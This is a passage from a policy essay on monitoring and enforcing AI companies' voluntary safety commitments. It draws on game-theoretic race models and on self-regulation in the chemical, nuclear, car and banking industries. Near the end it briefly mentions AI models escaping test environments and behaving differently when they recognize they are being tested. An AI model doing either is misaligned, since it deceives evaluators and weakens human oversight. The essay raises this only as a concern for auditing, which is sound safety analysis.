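The Midas Project's public log, Watchtower, records apparent violations by AI companies and edits to their policies, including unannounced edits. Gallagher sorts some of Watchtower's cases into companies that evade their rules, ignore them or change them. The Midas Project had already concluded in a February 2025 report that the sixteen companies that made promises in Seoul had fallen short of them (findings announced in a press release, The Midas Project 2025).

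Watchtower's staff also question companies, and the answers can provide evidence that isn't in any document. For example, Google told the group in reply to its questions that older evaluations covered the "Deep Think" update. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the update had been running on the new model, and that for seven days people were using a model whose evaluation Google had not published. Watchtower is run by a campaigning group that chooses its own cases, so its log is more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are.

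Other trackers mainly keep a record of policies and their changes. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks and when companies updated them. Open Terms Archive checks 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day. These documents govern how people may use the products, but the same method would work for safety frameworks. It would save the old text before a company could replace it, though someone would still have to distinguish deleted safeguards from minor corrections. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) notes that internet platforms, too, often change their policies with little or no direct notice to users.

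### Checking conduct against promises

Even a complete record of every text would not show whether developers did what they had promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* tested whether the sixteen companies that made those commitments had kept them. Its four researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

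Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The overall average is 52% on the publisher's summary page, 54% in the paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results. The last figure is probably right, because it matches the paper's separate averages for the six companies that belong to an industry association (74.4%) and the other ten (40.7%).

Companies did worst on securing model weights. Their average score was 17% according to the abstract, but 22.9% according to the results section. The higher figure cannot be correct if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, as the paper also reports. With three indicators, the other five companies could have scored at most two thirds each, for an overall average of no more than 21%.

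A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. The researchers suggest that companies report what they have done on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

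Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, examined whether the promises are precise enough to check. They scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and governs the whole process, and these four areas count equally. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

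The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, with a median of 18%. They are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Comparing them with what AI developers have already shown they can write is more informative. A framework that combined the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, but it published its reasons for every score so that others could check them.

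Vague wording makes both breaches and withdrawals harder to detect. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that has never stated how much risk it considers unacceptable can accept more without changing its written commitment.

### What happens inside the company

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but usually not when its own staff start using one. They also cannot see unpublished test results or whether a promised safeguard is switched on. A developer could therefore breach a commitment on internal use before anyone outside knew the model existed. The summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires go to California officials, not to the public.

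The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with evidence that OpenAI had volunteered. As Gallagher points out, the company made its concession about its safeguards on page 29 of its safety report. Without that page, the Midas Project would have found its case much harder to make. A company that disclosed less would have been less exposed to criticism, whatever it was doing.

Independent auditors could examine what the public cannot. Without them, as Stelling and colleagues observe, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is doing more or less than it has written down. Few of the twelve frameworks they assessed would help much with this. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews that covered its procedures but not whether they had made its models safe. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without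 interference.

An auditor also needs the earlier versions of a framework. Zhu warns that an auditor who compares the company's conduct only with the current text will accept every silent revision as the new baseline. The company could then pass its audit every year while steadily weakening its commitments.

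## Does punishing broken promises lead developers to promise less?

Better monitoring makes it riskier for a developer to break a promise, but it doesn't require the developer to make one. If nobody punishes breaches, a developer risks nothing by making a promise, so outsiders learn little from it. If the penalty for a breach is heavy, a developer that is free to choose its commitments may promise very little. A company that promised to pause and failed to do so could then be penalized, while a rival that had never offered to pause would face no penalty.

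### A race between two developers

The answer depends partly on what a developer gets in return for its promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this question with a game in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, such as control of a new market. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs c and moves it one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also share a smaller benefit b every round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it gained.

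In the paper's main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, W is 100 and B is 10,000. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round if the chance of disaster is 50%.

| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 76.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) | 38.5 |

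Finishing sooner raises these averages. An unsafe developer needs only about 67 rounds to finish, so the whole prize is worth 150 a round to it. Its share of the smaller benefit adds 2.4, for a total of 152.4, and halving that to account for the chance of disaster gives 76.2.

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. But if both are unsafe, each gets 38.5 instead of the 51 they could have had.

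This conflict arises only at certain levels of risk. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the behavior that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals usually spreads. At a 50% chance of disaster, unsafe work earns an average of 57.35 against such a mix, and safe work earns 25.8. Varying the chance of disaster produces three zones.

| Zone | Chance of disaster | With s = 1.5 | Better for the two developers | What spreads |
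|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |
| Dilemma | Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Low risk | Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |

Punishing all unsafe work can help in the dilemma zone. In the low-risk zone it makes both developers worse off, which the paper calls over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know the chance of disaster, which nobody knows when a technology is new.

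### Punishing only developers that signed

Han and colleagues propose letting two developers decide whether to sign an agreement to work safely, and punishing only those that sign and then break it. The agreement takes effect only if both sign.

| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Works safely if the rival signs too, otherwise unsafely |
| PS | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that signs and cheats |
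| AU-in | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| AS-out | No | Works safely |
| AU-out | No | Works unsafely |

The punishment slows the cheat down. An outside institution can impose it, or the other signatory can, but doing so slows that signatory too. In the paper's example of efficient punishment, the cheat slows from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5 and the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher finishes first. In the inefficient example, the punisher stops moving and the cheat wins slowly. Some developers then sign with no intention of complying.

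In simulations with 100 developers, most refused to sign the agreement and worked unsafely when the risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most signed, complied and punished those that broke it. At higher levels of risk, most worked safely without signing. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. So the threat of punishment did not put developers off signing in the range where the agreement mattered most.

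The reason is easier to see with a fine, a simplification the paper does not use. Suppose an institution fines any signatory that works unsafely. If both developers have signed, cheating earns 76.2 minus the fine and complying earns 51, so any fine above 25.2 a round makes complying the better choice. A developer could avoid the fine by refusing to sign, but its rival would then work unsafely too, and the developer would earn only 38.5. A developer that intends to comply therefore gains 12.5 a round by signing.

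### Why a promise made alone is different

Most safety commitments are unilateral. A developer publishes one, and its rivals owe it nothing in return. The next table compares unilateral commitments with mutual agreements, with a fine of 30 a round for breaking a promise.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe only under a mutual agreement | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
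| Promise safety and keep the promise | 51 | 51 | 0.6 |
| Promise safety and break the promise | 46.2 | 46.2 | 8.5 |
| Promise nothing and work unsafely | 38.5 | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If the rival would act the same with or without the promise, the developer does best by promising nothing, however large the fine. A large enough fine would make the developer keep a promise it had already made, but it would have been better off not making that promise. In this model, punishing breaches discourages unilateral promises but supports mutual ones.

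A footnote in the paper reports similar results when developers willing to sign an agreement work safely even without one. But in the appendix the footnote cites, signatories that punish cheats still switch to unsafe work when the other side refuses to sign. If every signatory worked safely no matter what the other side did, refusing to sign would earn 76.2, as in the middle column of the table.

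Copying a rival's behavior during the race is not enough either, so developers have to make the agreement before it starts. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added developers that start out safe and then repeat their rival's last move, and found no improvement in safety. This is probably because a rival that gains half a step in the first round stays ahead even if the other developer copies it from then on.

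Anthropic's current policy has something in common with AS-in, since the company promises to delay a highly capable model if every competitor that has such a model has contained the risk. But no competitor has agreed to do the same, and the promise is part of a voluntary policy.

Rewards could support a promise that a developer makes alone. In the table, paying a developer more than 37.9 a round for keeping its promise would make promising better than silence, even against an unsafe rival. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a related arrangement for companies choosing between technologies. A third party organizes the commitments, charges a fee to join, and can reward compliance as well as punish breach. The 2020 paper by Han and colleagues found that rewards, unlike punishments, did not cause over-regulation. However, if taxes funded the rewards, the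 public would be paying developers not to endanger it.

### More than two developers

With more developers, cheating becomes more tempting. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing the smaller benefit among up to five developers, with the same values of b, c and s. If five developers compete for the original prize, each earns 19.8 a round when all are safe, but a developer that cheats alone earns 75.5. The fine needed to deter cheating therefore rises from 25.2 to 55.7. The gain from an agreement falls from 12.5 a round to 4.4, and if everyone must sign before it takes effect, a single refusal blocks it.

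Restraint by one developer may still do some good. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three race, each devotes 50%. If one slows almost to a stop, the others partly follow, cutting their share to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that slowed all three to the same pace would reduce it to 6%, but Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed starting risk.

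Gan also shows how developers can keep a promise but offset its benefit. If all three raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise their spending on capabilities to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A promise about safety spending can therefore achieve less than it seems to if it doesn't limit speed. An agreement to limit speed would raise legal questions, since competition authorities are wary of rivals that agree to restrict their activities.

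### Breaches that nobody sees

In the race model, a signatory learns after each round whether its rival cheated, but real developers can hide much of what they do before release. If an institution catches only one breach in four, the fine needed to make complying worthwhile rises from 25.2 to 100.8 a round, which is more than a developer earns by cheating successfully.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model without fines. Two firms may hold back voluntarily because a disaster would end the profits of both. In equilibrium, they race if the risk is low, hold back if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. An agreement between developers would therefore need inspections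 of internal models as well as penalties.

### Harm that the payoffs leave out

The race model counts only the developers' gains and losses, which is its most serious omission for third parties. The 2020 paper by Han and colleagues justifies its focus by describing AI risk as more a risk to individual developers or users than to everyone collectively. That may be true of a faulty product, but a pathogen or a large cyberattack would mostly hurt people who were neither developers nor users.

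Counting harm to outsiders can change which policy is best under the model. At a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each a round, compared with 51 if both are safe. This falls in the low-risk zone, where the paper would leave them alone. Together they gain 21.2 a round by being unsafe, or about 1,413 over the whole race. If a disaster would also do more than about 7,070 in harm to other people, the expected harm to them exceeds that gain. This threshold is below the prize of 10,000, so the harm to outsiders doesn't have to be enormous to make low-risk innovation a net loss for developers and outsiders combined.

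The paper describes developers that refuse to sign and then work unsafely as "honest", and it exempts them from punishment. This is sensible if they risk only their own money. But a developer that openly refuses to take precautions endangers third parties as much as one that secretly breaks its word. The models in Gan and in Fudenberg and Koh also omit losses to third parties from the payoffs, so none of these models can show how much safety a mutual agreement should require.

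### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a shorter race in pairs, with the same payoffs in each round but no agreement to sign. Each unsafe move added to a player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying the race. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum chance was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

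Instead, players were more likely to make an unsafe move just after their rival had made one, or when they had fallen behind. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of an unsafe move in the next round. These patterns come from unplanned, exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than planned results.

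The experiment supports the assumption that people's restraint depends on what their rivals do, which is why a mutual agreement can work. It also gives some reason to doubt that raising a penalty will always change behavior, although a guaranteed fine might work better than a chance of losing one's winnings. The players had no shareholders or lawyers. Fernández Domingos and Han say commitment and monitoring still need to be tested.

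Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same race game in groups of up to five. Adding players had no consistent effect, and models that could recite the rules often failed to keep track of the game. The models' choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Weak wording without a penalty

A developer that has to make a promise can word it so that it is hard to break. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's framework using a method from the study of design for identifying which actions an object allows, encourages, requests or demands from its users. The paper finds that the framework requests some tests and safeguards but demands none.

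Much of the study's case concerns the chief executive's powers. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, sets the budget and staffing for safety work, and can reject the group's recommendations or act without it. The board can reverse these decisions, but the framework does not require it to. By the study's count, OpenAI also prioritized only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk for testing, although some of the others, such as unfair discrimination, have little to do with the severe harms the framework is meant to address.

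Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework guarantees nothing, partly because their method treats it as materially only a PDF file. By that standard, no company could write a binding promise, however strict its wording. The clauses on the chief executive's discretion are better evidence for their conclusion, and these clauses matter more now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A chief executive who overrules the safety advisers under those clauses is still following the framework, so the law gives outsiders no protection from that decision.

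OpenAI published this version in April 2025, before California passed the law, so fear of the law's penalties cannot explain the weak wording. Stelling and colleagues found similar vagueness in the other frameworks they assessed that year. Companies already preferred vague commitments when breaking one brought only some embarrassment, and a legal penalty gives them another reason to prefer them.

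### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic puts its legal duties in one document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its voluntary promises in another, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it wrote that the policy would set out what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. The two documents were still separate in July 2026, when Anthropic compared them on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices.

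| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting legal requirements | Voluntary safety policy |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Loss of control | AI sabotage and loss of control | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings |
| Other risks | Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Automated research in key fields, such as AI development |

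The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy in some respects, but listing a risk does not commit a company to any particular safeguard against it.

When Anthropic announced the framework, it praised SB 53 for stopping companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices they had adopted voluntarily. But the law protected the practice of publishing a framework, not the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later.

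The most demanding promise was in the document where breaking it carried less legal risk, which is roughly what the dilemma predicts. Fear of California's small fines is unlikely to be the whole explanation. European fines are much larger, and a finding that the company had broken the law could also drive customers away. A more favorable explanation is that a company may want one stable document for regulators and another in which it can try out ideas it does not yet know how to carry out. If every such idea became a legal duty as soon as it was published, Anthropic might never have proposed a pause.

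### Whether a duty to publish leaves room for silence

Laws such as SB 53 require developers to publish a framework covering set subjects, so developers cannot simply say nothing. But a developer can still promise only "appropriate" mitigations, which gives a court very little to enforce.

In the race model, vague wording would let a developer sign the agreement and cheat without paying the fine. If its rival believed the promise and stayed safe, the developer would earn 76.2 a round, compared with 51 for complying with a precise promise. If the rival recognized that the promise was empty and worked unsafely too, the developer would earn 38.5, the same as for refusing to sign. A vague promise therefore benefits the developer only while others believe it. Rivals, customers and governments can remove much of that benefit by giving developers no credit for promises they cannot check.

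xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying for a vaguer standard after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory, but its reason is unknown. Legal pressure can also push the other way, as when OpenAI promised clearer wording after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although that wording would also narrow the requirement.

New York's demand for more detail should help a little, but a company can describe its procedures at length without saying what would make it stop. A stronger law could set a strict default for every subject on which a framework is too vague to check. For instance, if a developer did not specify what level of risk would stop a release, the regulator's level would apply. Developers would then have a reason to make precise promises, at least if the default was stricter than what they would have written themselves. But officials would have to write those defaults, and supporters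 of enforcing companies' own promises had hoped to avoid that work.

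## What voluntary schemes in other industries show

Other industries have also tried to manage risks to outsiders through promises instead of government rules. The table compares four of these schemes.

| Scheme | Promise | Who checked | What a defector lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Responsible Care (1989) | Follow codes for managing safety and pollution | Each company at first; outside auditors from 2005 | Membership in theory, but nobody was expelled in the first decade | No faster cut in pollution than at other companies, but probably fewer accidents |
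| Nuclear power: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | Meet standards above the legal minimum | Institute staff and experts from other plants | Cheaper insurance, standing among other chief executives, and possibly the regulator's trust | Fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Cars: European makers' agreement (1998) | Average emissions of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008 | The makers and the European Commission | Nothing | A missed target, then a binding law |
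| Banking: Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021) | Net-zero emissions from lending and investment by 2050, with targets for 2030 | A secretariat backed by the United Nations | Membership | Mass departures and closure in 2025 |

### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry's reputation, and few people distinguished one company from another. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

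The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how much and how. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have been enough. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so, and antitrust law limited its power to impose other penalties.

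King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers first weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry that year, and compared this with what it did emit:

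Relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

They put these differences on a common scale, averaged them across each company's plants, and tracked how the average changed each year, so a company could not score well just by being small or making cleaner products.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference, but it relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that the scheme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the scheme would have looked like a success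 without a comparison group.

The companies themselves did benefit from Responsible Care. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, and less once the scheme began. A voluntary scheme can thus repair an industry's reputation without reducing the pollution that people nearby breathe.

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, or about 15% assuming the same starting rate. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain. The record may be better for accidents than for pollution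 because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

The association later tightened the scheme. It responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and outside checks on security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

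The likely explanation is that the auditors certify a company's management system rather than its results. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, they confirm that the company has a system for continually improving its performance. A company can have such a system and still pollute more than its competitors. Audits that only compare an AI developer with its own framework have the same weakness.

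### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors, with a regulator behind it

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted by Barnett and King). The utilities feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant.

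The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compiled. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the US belongs to INPO. About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant, watches crews deal with simulated emergencies, rates the plant from 1 to 5, and tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. INPO has a budget of about $110 million. It expected to borrow 650 people from its members for short assignments in 2025, so people who run similar plants do much of the checking.

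INPO shares its reports with the industry's mutual insurer, so a poor rating can raise a utility's premiums. If a utility does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO also makes sure the regulator learns of any violation of federal rules that the utility has failed to report. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

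INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and that the typical plant now achieves more than 93% of its possible output. This is weaker evidence than the chemical study because every operator joined, leaving no American plants for comparison. Federal rules and operators' experience also improved over the same years. Safety is also unusually profitable in this industry. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). A developer that pauses an AI model gets no comparable saving.

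INPO keeps its ratings confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly. The regulator can see some of INPO's work, but people living near a plant have to trust both organizations. A similar body for AI might find more problems than a public audit would, but it would not help outsiders see whether a company had weakened its safeguards.

The scheme now has trouble attracting new companies. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the regulator would oversee small reactors. Meanwhile, the regulator planned fewer inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture strong. That culture developed under a regulator that could close a plant, and it may not survive if the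 regulator relies on it too much.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO. Morse stresses in *BP Deepwater Horizon* that the commission saw this body as a supplement to government regulation.

### Cars: a collective target that nobody had to meet

In July 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, down from about 186 grams in 1995. The promise depended partly on foreign rivals making a similar effort, and Japanese and Korean makers soon promised to reach the same level by 2009. The European Commission said it would propose a law if the makers failed.

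Unlike the chemical codes, this promise had a numerical target and a deadline, and officials collected the data. But the target applied to the industry's average, and no company had its own target. Fiat and Peugeot-Citroën, which sold many small cars, came close to 140 grams, while BMW and Daimler stayed far above it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company can therefore leave the work to others.

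New cars averaged 153.6 grams in 2008. By then the Commission had proposed a law, which the EU adopted in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each maker its own target based on the weight of its cars. For every car sold, a maker over its target owed €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 10 grams would have owed €710 million.

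Official emissions fell by 22% in seven years, to 119.5 grams in 2015, compared with a 17% fall over the previous 13 years, although fuel prices, taxes and the recession also affected what people bought. Much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars' real emissions exceeded their official figures by less than 10% in 2001 but by about 40% in 2015. With a 40% gap, a car rated at 119.5 grams would have emitted about 167 on the road. Penalties made carmakers take the target seriously but also made it more profitable to do well on the test.

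### Banking: a promise that was free to leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set 2030 targets within 18 months of joining, but a bank that left lost only its membership.

*Business as Usual* (2024), a study of European loans by Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted for decarbonization any more than other banks had. The promise had apparently made little difference at many member banks even before the departures began.

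Republican officials in the US had been investigating members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and warning that joint climate targets might violate antitrust law. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, staying in the alliance looked riskier. Goldman Sachs left on December 6, and the other five of the six largest US banks left by January 7. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left next. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to align with 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership organization, leaving only optional guidance for banks.

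Many of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but within months of leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for the emissions it financed. Each departure also made the next one easier, because a bank that left later attracted less attention and more of its peers had already left. Something similar could happen if several AI developers joined an agreement that any of them could leave immediately.

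### What treaties require of a country that leaves

Treaties often prevent countries from leaving immediately. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe those events. A law or an agreement among developers could adapt this procedure for safety frameworks.

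| Element | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Possible rule for a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | The developer publishes the new text 90 days before it takes effect |
| Reasons | A statement of the extraordinary events | The developer lists every commitment it would weaken and gives evidence for the change |
| Consultation | None required, though the Security Council can discuss the withdrawal | The developer meets the regulator and affected groups, and answers their objections in public |
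| Interim safeguards | The treaty binds the country until the notice ends | The old safeguards continue for existing models and any model finished during the notice period |

Anthropic gave detailed reasons when it removed its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, but the new policy took effect immediately. With three months' notice, the old commitment would have lasted until late May. During that time, rivals could have offered to make the same commitment, which would have addressed Anthropic's main reason for dropping it. A regulator would probably have to arrange any talks between the companies because of competition law.

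The interim safeguards would work like the rule suggested by the privacy cases, which would let a developer weaken a promise only for future models. A regulator would need the power to grant exceptions to both, for instance so that a developer does not have to tell thieves in advance which defenses it plans to lower.

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines goes further. A country must give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025, while they were at peace. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from completing a withdrawal while it had a model above the relevant danger threshold. A developer that wanted to weaken its promise would have to do so before it had such a model, when the public still had time to respond.

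### What North Korea's withdrawal shows about notice

On March 12, 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspicious sites. The notice period gave the US time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium program, and the freeze lasted until 2002.

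In December 2002 North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors. On January 10, 2003, it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other countries disputed this, but the UN Security Council took no action. North Korea kept its nuclear facilities and later said it had extracted plutonium from fuel rods the inspectors had been monitoring. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

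A rule for AI developers could prevent some of these problems. A developer that suspended its notice of withdrawal would have to serve the full notice period if it gave notice again. Even after the developer left the agreement, the safeguards would still apply to models built under them. The treaty lets each country decide for itself whether events justify leaving, so under this rule someone other than the developer would judge its reasons.

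But no wording could have made the Security Council act. Notice gives others time to respond, but it protects third parties only if someone has the power and the will to use that time. It also doesn't protect them from a developer that breaks its promise first and gives notice afterward.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

INPO, the nuclear scheme, has only 22 members, and AI also has few leading developers. Fewer than 22 AI developers had published safety frameworks at the end of 2025. But King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition among nuclear utilities, so one plant lost little by helping another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. A reactor also needs a license and stays in one place, whereas a new AI developer can start abroad or build on a model whose weights anyone can download. The planned AI standards body would start with a gap similar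 to INPO's.

AI companies share a reputation to some extent, as the reaction to the break-ins of 2026 showed. This gives them a reason to improve the industry's image, but members of the chemical industry's voluntary scheme did that without cutting pollution faster than non-members. A shared reputation also weakens as outsiders get better at telling companies apart. A developer that the public recognizes as careful has less to fear from a careless rival's accident, and so less reason to police that rival.

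Performance is harder to measure in AI than in any of the four industries. Officials could weigh chemicals and test exhaust, but nobody can count the catastrophes that precautions prevented. INPO handles the same problem by watching for warning signs, such as emergency shutdowns and mistakes in simulated accidents. An AI body could count how often models leave their test environments, how easily outside testers defeat a filter, and how quickly a company notices a staged theft. As with the car tests, the results could be misleading, because developers could train models to do well on known tests and some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

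A credible regulator matters most, because regulators made the nuclear scheme enforceable and eventually set a binding limit for Europe's carmakers. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this role for AI. The US government has used its power both to restrict Anthropic's models and to punish the company for setting its own limits. A developer could therefore, like the banks, have more to fear from its government for keeping a promise than for dropping it. RAND describes several ways to enforce security standards for AI, including a program that would authorize developers for federal use. The risk of losing that authorization would give a developer a strong reason to comply, but only if officials wanted the safeguards.

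Replacing a voluntary commitment with a law can also take too long. Carmakers made their promise in 1998, and the first binding limits applied in 2012. An AI developer might train and release several models in a fraction of that time, and a legislature is unlikely to pass a law during a 90-day notice period. Lawmakers could instead write the rule in advance and have it take effect automatically if a developer weakens its commitment. The developer would then gain little from doing so, because the legal limit would apply from the day its notice ended.

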